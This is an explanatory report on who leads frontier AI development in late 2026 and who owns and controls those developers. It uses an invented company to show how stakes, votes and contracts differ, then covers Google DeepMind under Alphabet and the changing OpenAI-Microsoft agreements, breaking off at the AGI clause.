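# The leading developers of advanced AI and who owns them

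## The leading developers and the ways one can be owned

Only a few organisations are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; and Google DeepMind, the laboratory inside Google that makes Gemini. The next strongest come from xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns; Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram; and a group of Chinese developers that includes Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, but they matter more to the industry as shareholders in other developers and as suppliers of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models).

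The ownership of these companies is unusual. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic while selling AI models that compete with Claude, and Microsoft is in the same position with OpenAI. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, M.G. Siegler estimated in 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank held about 46% of OpenAI, counting money they had promised but not yet paid in. For Anthropic, Siegler's total for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft was about 37%. These estimates are rough because Siegler pieced them together from company filings and the valuations at successive funding rounds, but their order of magnitude is hard to dispute.

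### Who leads, and by what measure

Most public comparisons of capability use one of two composite scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Office work, coding and science each account for a quarter of the weight, and general knowledge and reasoning make up the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October and put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or withheld answers, so that the answers are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on this version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports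 a five-point gain over a predecessor that scored 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60. The next models score much lower, with 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder (Meta has a stronger version), and 32 for the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai in October.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a different method, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale so that models can be compared even after older tests have become too easy to separate them. The institute fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had reported a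 score of 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which they called Google's closest approach to the frontier since February.

A five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The lead over OpenAI may have shrunk, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after Epoch published those figures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names it and Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the index.

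Both composites rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, but narrower tests give different orders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the Epoch index by subject and found OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics, with 170, but three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on work tasks, Anthropic (1,866), Meta (1,857) and Moonshot (1,856) are effectively tied, since each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. On the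 Intelligence Index, however, Meta and Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, trail Anthropic by about 20 points.

The order also changes quickly, most of all below second place. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among all developers, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. By mid-November Google was third. Part of that rise may come from the new version of the index, but Google had also released several models in between. xAI is the hardest of the leading American developers to place. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the old version of the index at the start of September, level with OpenAI's best model at the time and five points behind Anthropic's, but scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. xAI does better still when people vote on which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had it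 second in March, slightly ahead of Google, with OpenAI fourth and Alibaba and DeepSeek further down. That ranking is now nine months old and mainly shows how close the top four were.

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is near the top of any of these lists. Amazon introduced its Nova family of models in December 2024 and sells them through its cloud business, alongside Claude and other developers' models. Its best result so far is Ergo, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated in early December 2026 that Ergo was the best American model of that kind and about six months behind the best closed models; Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best from any country, was about three months behind. That is better than Epoch AI's researchers would have predicted early in the year, when they judged the laboratories at Google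 and Meta much more advanced than those at Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft's business relies more on OpenAI's models than on its own.

### Chips, customers and money

Ranking the same companies by the chips they own nearly reverses the order. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts in "H100 equivalents", so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 chips. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, a group that sometimes includes the software company Oracle, own most of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. They rent most of it from cloud providers, which are companies that rent out compute and often resell AI models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud provider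 CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large stand-alone AI developer that owned most of its compute.

Epoch AI stresses that these data track who owns chips, not who uses them, which matters for any argument about power in the industry. A chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses counts as Amazon's. Google's chips serve Google DeepMind, but also Google Search, advertising and outside cloud customers, and Epoch's researchers write that they do not know how the big cloud companies' totals divide among such purposes. Ownership itself is not always clear-cut, because some data centres belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans. The figures therefore don't show how much compute each developer has for training its next model. They are clearer by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI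 compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

OpenAI and Google have the most users. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said a month later that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The gap is wider than it looks, because someone who opens an app once a month is included in every monthly total but only about one weekly total in four. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described OpenAI in February as mostly a consumer business and Anthropic as mainly serving companies, with software developers among its keenest customers.

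Revenue is harder to compare. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. There is no matching figure for Google or Meta, where AI improves advertising and search as well as being a product in itself, so its earnings are mixed with those of the larger business. Revenue also doesn't show how much a developer depends on others. In the same February article, Axios put OpenAI's long-term obligations to other technology companies at more than $1.4 trillion.

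### How the developers came about

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though companies and contracts define the term differently. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and in 2023 merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division.

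The sale worried Elon Musk, who had been an early investor in DeepMind. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk left its board in 2018 after a dispute over who should run it. A year later OpenAI, short of money for compute, set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

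Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. The founders have mostly explained the split as a disagreement about safety and the direction of the company; Siegler suspects that Microsoft's money was also part of the reason. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and Google, and SpaceX took it over in February 2026. Founders who wanted independence have soon given some of it up to pay for compute. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, but within six years some of their colleagues had left to start Anthropic, which now has Google among its largest shareholders.

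### What it means to own part of a company

A stake is the percentage of a company's equity that an investor holds. Stakes can be a very poor measure of control, though people tend to read them as one and news reports about AI companies usually lead with them. Larch, an invented developer, illustrates the problem.

Larch has 1,000 shares worth $10 million each, so the company is worth $10 billion. Its founders hold 200 shares with ten votes each. Pension funds and other outside investors hold 500 shares with one vote each. Harbour, a cloud provider, holds the other 300 as non-voting shares, which carry a claim on profits and value but no ordinary vote. Harbour owns 30% of Larch, the largest stake of any single company, but has none of the 2,500 votes. The founders own 20% and have 2,000 votes, or 80%.

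Larch's founders do not fully control the company, because its charter lets a charitable trust appoint three of the five directors. The trust owns no shares with a claim on profits, but the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the budget, so the trust's appointees have the most authority over ordinary business. The founders' votes decide who fills the other two board seats and settle major questions that go to shareholders, such as a merger.

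Larch also owns no chips. It rents them from a second cloud provider, Quarry, which has no shares, votes or board seat in Larch. Quarry's contract includes a revenue share, which gives it a fixed 10% of Larch's sales. If Larch sells $1 billion worth of services in a year and spends $800 million on everything else, Quarry takes $100 million, leaving $100 million in profit. If Larch pays all of that out, Harbour gets $30 million, the founders $20 million and the outside investors $50 million, so Quarry receives more than any shareholder. If Quarry refuses to rent Larch more chips next year, Larch may be unable to train its next model, whatever its directors decide.

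An investor without votes can still negotiate influence by contract. It may get the right to approve a sale of the company, or a seat for an observer, who attends board meetings and reads the board's papers but does not vote. According to Siegler, Apple came close to taking both a stake in OpenAI and an observer's seat on its board before backing out. When the investor is a competitor, an observer's seat can matter as much as a vote because it lets a rival's employee see the company's prices and plans.

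An owner's percentage can also fall without the owner selling anything, when the company issues new shares to others. This is called dilution. If Larch sells 250 new shares to a new investor for $2.5 billion, Harbour still has 300 shares, but out of 1,250, so its stake drops from 30% to 24%. That stake is still worth $3 billion, because the company is now worth $12.5 billion instead of $10 billion. Siegler estimated that OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in early 2026 would dilute Microsoft's stake from 27% to about 23%. AI companies raise money so often that a percentage even a few months old is probably wrong.

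Convertible notes make ownership even harder to measure. A convertible note is a loan to a company that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Suppose an investor lends Larch $1 billion with the right to swap the loan for 100 shares. Until it converts the loan, it has no stake and no votes, but its claim comes ahead of the shareholders' if Larch goes bankrupt. After it converts, there are 1,350 shares and Harbour's stake falls to about 22%. If the share price triples before then, the right to those 100 shares is worth $3 billion, three times the loan. Figures for the same investor can therefore differ widely depending on whether they include the notes. By Siegler's reading, one Amazon annual report valued the company's Anthropic shares at $14.8 billion and its Anthropic convertible notes at $45.8 billion, so counting only the shares would have left out about three quarters of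 the holding.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This form gives directors legal protection if they put, for example, safety ahead of profit in a particular decision, but it only weakly compels them to do so. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders who own more than a set minimum can sue directors for neglecting that balance; customers and the general public cannot. The form also doesn't determine who elects the directors, which usually matters more.

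Cross-ownership means that a company holds shares in a competitor. Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI are examples, and so is Harbour's stake in Larch if Harbour also sells AI models. Common ownership means that the same outside investor holds shares in several competitors, as when one pension fund owns part of Larch and part of each of Larch's rivals. Amazon fits both descriptions, because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI and has invested in both. Siegler adds Amazon's two stakes, 20% of one company and a prospective 6% of the other, to get 26%. It would be better to keep them separate, because the sum isn't a percentage of either company.

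### Owners and votes in December 2026

In several rows of the table, the holders with the most money at stake are not the people who make the decisions. Vanguard and BlackRock, which manage index funds for millions of savers, appear repeatedly because they own shares in nearly every large listed American company. Most of the developers inside larger companies have no shares of their own to buy, so their entries describe the parent company.

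| Developer | Legal form | Largest holders | Who has voting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, SoftBank | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public | Amazon and Google, with the founders and staff | Under the structure in its filing, a trust elects most of the board, and the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
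| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which the listed company Alphabet owns outright | Vanguard, BlackRock, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin, through shares with ten votes each |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Division of a listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, Vanguard, BlackRock | Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
| Moonshot AI | Chinese start-up | Its founders and outside investors, Alibaba among them | The founders, as far as is known |
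| DeepSeek | Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang |
| Alibaba's AI laboratory | Division of a listed company | Investment funds | No single shareholder; a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the directors |
| Amazon's AI laboratory | Division of a listed company | Jeff Bezos, Vanguard, BlackRock | No single holder; one vote per share |
| Microsoft's AI division | Division of a listed company | Vanguard, BlackRock | No single holder; one vote per share |

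## Google DeepMind as a part of Alphabet

Alphabet, the holding company for Google's businesses, owns all of Google DeepMind, so outsiders, including rivals, cannot buy shares in the laboratory. Alphabet also provides the money and chips that OpenAI and Anthropic have had to bargain for with other companies. In exchange, DeepMind has lost most of its independence, although its managers spent years trying to keep some.

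### The purchase and the promised ethics board

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but declined to disclose the price. AFP (2014) cited reports of between $400 million and $500 million. The technology site The Information, in passages reprinted by TheDomains (2014), cited people familiar with the deal who put the price at more than $500 million. Later accounts often give £400 million, which was worth about $650 million at the time. Even the highest of these figures equals little more than a day of Alphabet's current spending on data centres and equipment.

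Facebook had also held serious talks to buy DeepMind in late 2013, but The Information's sources could not explain why they failed. Analysts who spoke to the Financial Times thought Google had offered better terms, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from USI, the Swiss university where DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg took his doctorate.

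In an unusual term of the acquisition, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology, as Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. DeepMind had its new owner's promise but no shares or votes with which to enforce it. Google never published a list of the board's members.

### The bid for independence

DeepMind's senior managers spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, arguing that their research was too sensitive for ordinary corporate control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces its opening.

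Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, listed two of the managers' proposals: a partial spin-out, which would have left Google owning only part of DeepMind, and a legal form that non-profit groups use. DeepMind got neither. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review its work, so Google would largely be judging its own use of the technology.

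Google had little to lose by refusing DeepMind's requests. As a wholly owned subsidiary, DeepMind could not look for another investor, as a start-up can when it dislikes an investor's terms. Its only real leverage was that its researchers might leave.

### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI research group, Google Brain, which had worked largely apart from DeepMind. According to an article carried by Euronext, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught Google off guard. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, merged the two groups. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind became chief executive of the combined laboratory, and Jeff Dean, a prominent Google engineer, became its chief scientist.

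Hassabis has since explained the merger mainly by a shortage of compute. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, February 2026) quotes him telling Fortune that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. The 2023 announcement also stressed speed and products. According to BestHub's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify decision-making, and the new leadership included a vice-president for products. The merger gave Hassabis a much larger laboratory, which had far more responsibility for Google's commercial success.

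### What the laboratory gains

For most of its time under Google, DeepMind could rely on profits from search advertising, which are still enormous but no longer cover Alphabet's spending on AI. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported operating income of $40.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and capital spending of $51.4 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $9.1 billion. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in June by selling equity, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. It expects capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

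Not all of this money is for DeepMind, since the same data centres run Google's products and serve its cloud customers. DeepMind still has an advantage over independent developers, because Alphabet raised the money by diluting its own shareholders, and DeepMind did not have to offer anyone a board seat or promise to buy a particular company's chips.

Google also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It launched the first in 2015 and had reached the seventh generation by March 2026. That month, Alphabet's finance chief told investors that the company's chips, data centres, research and distribution formed one "full stack". Its own chips make Google less dependent on Nvidia, but it still uses Nvidia's chips as well. Google also leases some data centres in addition to building its own.

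Distribution is probably the hardest of these advantages for a rival to copy. Google can put a new Gemini model into Search, YouTube, the Chrome browser and Android phones, where people encounter it without having chosen an AI product. It also sells Gemini to businesses through Google Cloud. In July 2026, Pichai said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest American companies by revenue, used Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI system for the workplace (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*).

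The same products also give Google revenue to lose, because people who get their answers from an AI model may click on fewer advertisements. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Gerut quotes a fund manager who described a fear of AI "cannibalizing the franchise". OpenAI has no comparable business to protect. Hassabis said in February that Google should disrupt its own business before someone else did. Google has so far followed this approach by putting AI answers at the top of its search results.

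### What it gives up

DeepMind's board answers only to Alphabet. DeepMind still exists as a British company, but Alphabet owns it through another company and can replace its directors. It has no equivalent of the foundation that appoints OpenAI's directors or the trust that elects most of Anthropic's.

In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The title of chairman carries less power at DeepMind than at an independent company, where the chairman leads the board that hires and dismisses the chief executive. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis said the move was his own decision and would give him time for the larger questions about AGI.

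Because DeepMind has no outside investors, it cannot raise money when Alphabet is reluctant to provide it, and its staff cannot own shares whose value depends on DeepMind alone. That same month, Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with fellow senior researchers Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud computing, but will not be its sole owner. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which he thought would be harder inside a listed company. DeepMind's managers had wanted similar freedom in 2021.

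DeepMind has also taken on more product work. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) describes a June 2025 memo in which Pichai made Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's technology chief, also responsible for AI-powered product development across Google. Since August 2026 Kavukcuoglu has overseen the Gemini app and developer teams along with Gemini's development and frontier research (9to5Google, 2026). This gives DeepMind more say over Google's products, but its head probably could not now decline to work on them.

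It is less clear whether this has harmed the research. Axios reported in August that several leading researchers had left for competitors and that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some people inside the company blamed partly on low morale. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar problems. Pressure to ship products might explain some of these problems, but independent laboratories also lose people and miss deadlines. Google's recovery to third place by mid-November suggests that the damage was not lasting.

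### Who could overrule DeepMind

Pichai can overrule the head of DeepMind directly. Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have enough votes to choose the board.

Page and Brin owe this power to Alphabet's three classes of share, whose rights are set out in its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. At the annual meeting in June 2026, the 835.8 million Class B shares made up 6.9% of all shares but had 58.9% of the votes. Page and Brin together controlled 52.7% of the votes. Their claim on Alphabet's profits is much smaller. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder resolution published by PRI, put it at less than 11% of the stock when they had 52% of the votes.

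Class C shares help preserve this majority because Alphabet can pay its staff in them without diluting anyone's vote. Shareholders approved another 200 million for that purpose at the June meeting. The share sale that month may have slightly reduced the founders' percentage. Even if Alphabet had sold the whole $84.8 billion as Class A shares, at the low price that followed its October results, Page and Brin would still have about 51% of the votes.

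All ten shareholder proposals at the meeting failed. A proposal to give every share an equal vote received about 31% support, or an estimated 96% excluding insiders' votes. Another concerned the board's oversight of AI. The directors opposed it, arguing that the whole board was already responsible for AI risks and had the technical knowledge to judge them.

Page and Brin also sit on the board's three-member executive committee, which Page chairs. Pichai is the third member. Hassabis told Fortune that Brin had been programming on recent projects, including Gemini, and that Page was involved in more strategic ways. Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone, so they can outvote everyone else only when they agree. The directors have legal duties to all shareholders, but no outside shareholder can remove them against the founders' wishes.

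### Dividing the compute

DeepMind has to share Google's AI chips with Search, Google's other products and cloud customers, some of which are its competitors. Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026 on top of the compute it rents from Google, and Meta has signed a cloud deal with Google, according to Epoch AI.

Pichai decides much of this personally, and spends an hour a week reviewing how TPUs are allocated by project and team. On the earnings call in July 2026, he told investors that the first priority was whatever Google needed "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI". StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), which summarizes the call, lists Search, YouTube and the main cloud products next. Even the chips set aside for cloud customers mostly run Google's own models and services.

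Customers who want the chips themselves increasingly have to house them outside Google's data centres. In April Alphabet said it would start selling TPUs to selected customers, as MarketBeat (2026) reported, and by July it was looking for more opportunities to install them in other companies' data centres. This saves Google space and electricity, but the chips must still come from a limited supply. Google has also used outside capacity, including SpaceX's, to meet some large customers' needs, despite the high short-term cost.

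Pichai was more explicit in an October interview with the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz. He said that DeepMind's frontier research had priority for compute and that Google Cloud was "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, so the supply in 2026 reflected decisions from 2024. A new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

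Pichai also explained in the interview why he puts the frontier first. According to *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, 龙's longer account in Chinese, he argued that a company at the frontier sees new abilities earlier and that better models help to build their successors. He was answering a popular argument among investors that cheaper models were good enough for most customers and that Google should rent out its chips instead of competing at the frontier.

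That gave him a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, and he did not quantify the lost revenue or DeepMind's share of the compute. The sacrifice cannot have crippled Google Cloud, whose revenue rose 103% in the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, while its operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud would presumably have grown even faster without it.

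Unlike DeepMind, the cloud customers are protected by contracts. By July they had signed up for $514 billion of future business, more than four years of cloud revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Google has to plan its capacity around those commitments. Pichai decides DeepMind's priority, and he or a successor could change it without breaking a contract.

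## OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft has had to get what it wanted from OpenAI by contract, because it has never had a vote on OpenAI's board or owned the company outright, as Alphabet owns DeepMind. Since 2019 it has supplied OpenAI with money and compute in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, part of its revenue and, for several years, all of its cloud business. The companies have renegotiated these terms repeatedly, and since January 2025 each revision has made it easier for OpenAI to work with Microsoft's competitors.

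The table compares the four main agreements. Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, and an API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The companies announced only some of the terms in 2019 and 2023, so those rows rely partly on press reports.

| Agreement | Cloud exclusivity | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Revenue share | Once AGI was declared |
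|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure was the only cloud provider | Preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI | None announced | Microsoft would have no rights to the AGI |
| January 2023 | Azure ran all of OpenAI's research, products and API | Licence to use and resell models that fell short of AGI | Reportedly 20% each way: OpenAI paid a fifth of its sales, and Microsoft a fifth of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models | Microsoft would keep the earlier models but have no rights to the AGI |
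| October 2025 | API products only on Azure; other products on any cloud | Exclusive until AGI; models and products until 2032; research methods until AGI or 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI would pay until a panel confirmed AGI | Exclusivity, the revenue share and the rights to research methods would end; the rights to models and products would not |
| April 2026 | None, though products normally launch first on Azure | Non-exclusive licence to models and products until 2032 | OpenAI pays the same percentage until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing | No announced term would change |

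### From the first billion to ChatGPT

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider, so part of the money went back to Microsoft. This is called circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

Microsoft made the deal partly out of fear of Google. A month earlier, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he had looked into Google's lead in training AI models and had become "very, very worried". The email became public years later in the US government's court case over Google's search business.

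In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI well known among programmers. Other companies could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API, while Microsoft had access to the model itself. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a much larger investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. It built OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and Office programs, and sold access to them to other businesses through Azure.

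For this money, Microsoft received a right to a portion of future profits, up to a cap, rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI's profit-making arm had an unusual structure that capped investors' returns. Press reports described Microsoft's interest as a 49% stake because it would reportedly receive 49% of the profits once it had recovered its investment. Microsoft insisted that it owned no part of OpenAI. The 49% figure is therefore not comparable with the percentages that the companies have published since 2025, and the difference is not the result of Microsoft selling shares.

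The $13 billion usually given as Microsoft's total investment is the amount it promised. The company had paid in $11.9 billion of that by the end of June 2026, seven years after the first deal, according to its annual report for that fiscal year.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had no duty to protect investors' returns. Microsoft was rebuilding its main products around OpenAI's models, but according to press reports at the time, the board informed it of the dismissal only about a minute before telling the public.

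Microsoft could not vote to reverse the decision, but it had strong leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. OpenAI had received only a fraction of the money from the 2023 deal, and much of the rest was to come as computing credit. Microsoft also had a licence to the existing models, so it could have kept selling them if OpenAI had collapsed. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher during the crisis.

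Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

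The directors relented late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

It is hard to say how much of this was Microsoft's doing. Most of the staff wanted Altman back, and the crisis threatened a deal in which many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. But threatening to resign is easier with another job waiting, and few employers could have offered jobs to an entire company, along with the computers and the rights to continue the same work. Microsoft's influence came from its contracts and its wealth, and it was effective because the staff also wanted him to return. If they had backed the directors, Microsoft's main remaining threat would have been to withhold money or compute, which would have damaged its own products.

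Microsoft got an observer's seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership between the two companies. Microsoft did not appoint any of OpenAI's directors.

### The end of exclusivity

OpenAI soon wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a programme of new data centres with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide new capacity and accepted a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier only if Microsoft declined the work. That summer OpenAI also agreed to use the cloud of Google, one of its main competitors (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

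Microsoft still had considerable bargaining power because OpenAI needed its agreement to turn the profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation with conventional shares. Microsoft's agreement was necessary because its capped right to profits would have to become shares in the new company. In October 2025, the two companies reached a deal in which Microsoft supported the conversion and received a stake of about 27%, which OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion.

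Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Such a contract, in which a developer agrees to spend a set sum on compute over several years, is called a compute commitment. The guaranteed order was probably worth more to Microsoft than the right to be asked first, because Microsoft couldn't keep up with demand and had already declined some of OpenAI's requests for capacity.

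The agreement also let OpenAI develop products with other companies, release some models with downloadable weights, and sell API access to American national security agencies on any cloud. Microsoft lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. But for most customers the API stayed exclusive to Azure, so a business that kept its data on Amazon's cloud still had to deal with Microsoft if it wanted to build OpenAI's models into its own software.

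That restriction lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The October agreement required OpenAI to sell API products only on Azure but let it sell other products anywhere, and a platform on which customers build their own agents does not fit clearly into either group. Microsoft complained but did not sue, according to Foley. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes OpenAI's plans with Amazon as the immediate reason for new talks, in which Altman and Nadella took part.

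The result, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. New products still come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and does not want to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share, which The Decoder puts at 20%, of what it earned from reselling the models.

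OpenAI gained more from the amendment than Microsoft did, at least in the short run. It could now reach Amazon's and Google's cloud customers, while Microsoft's cloud business lost its main advantage over theirs. But Microsoft saved money on each sale and no longer had to defend an exclusive right that OpenAI was already testing. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, saw a longer-term advantage for Microsoft, which can now offer whichever developer's models are best, while OpenAI has to keep producing the best models to attract cloud providers.

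### The AGI clause

OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent one company from controlling AGI, so they licensed Microsoft only the technology that came before AGI. This provision lasted six years and could have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

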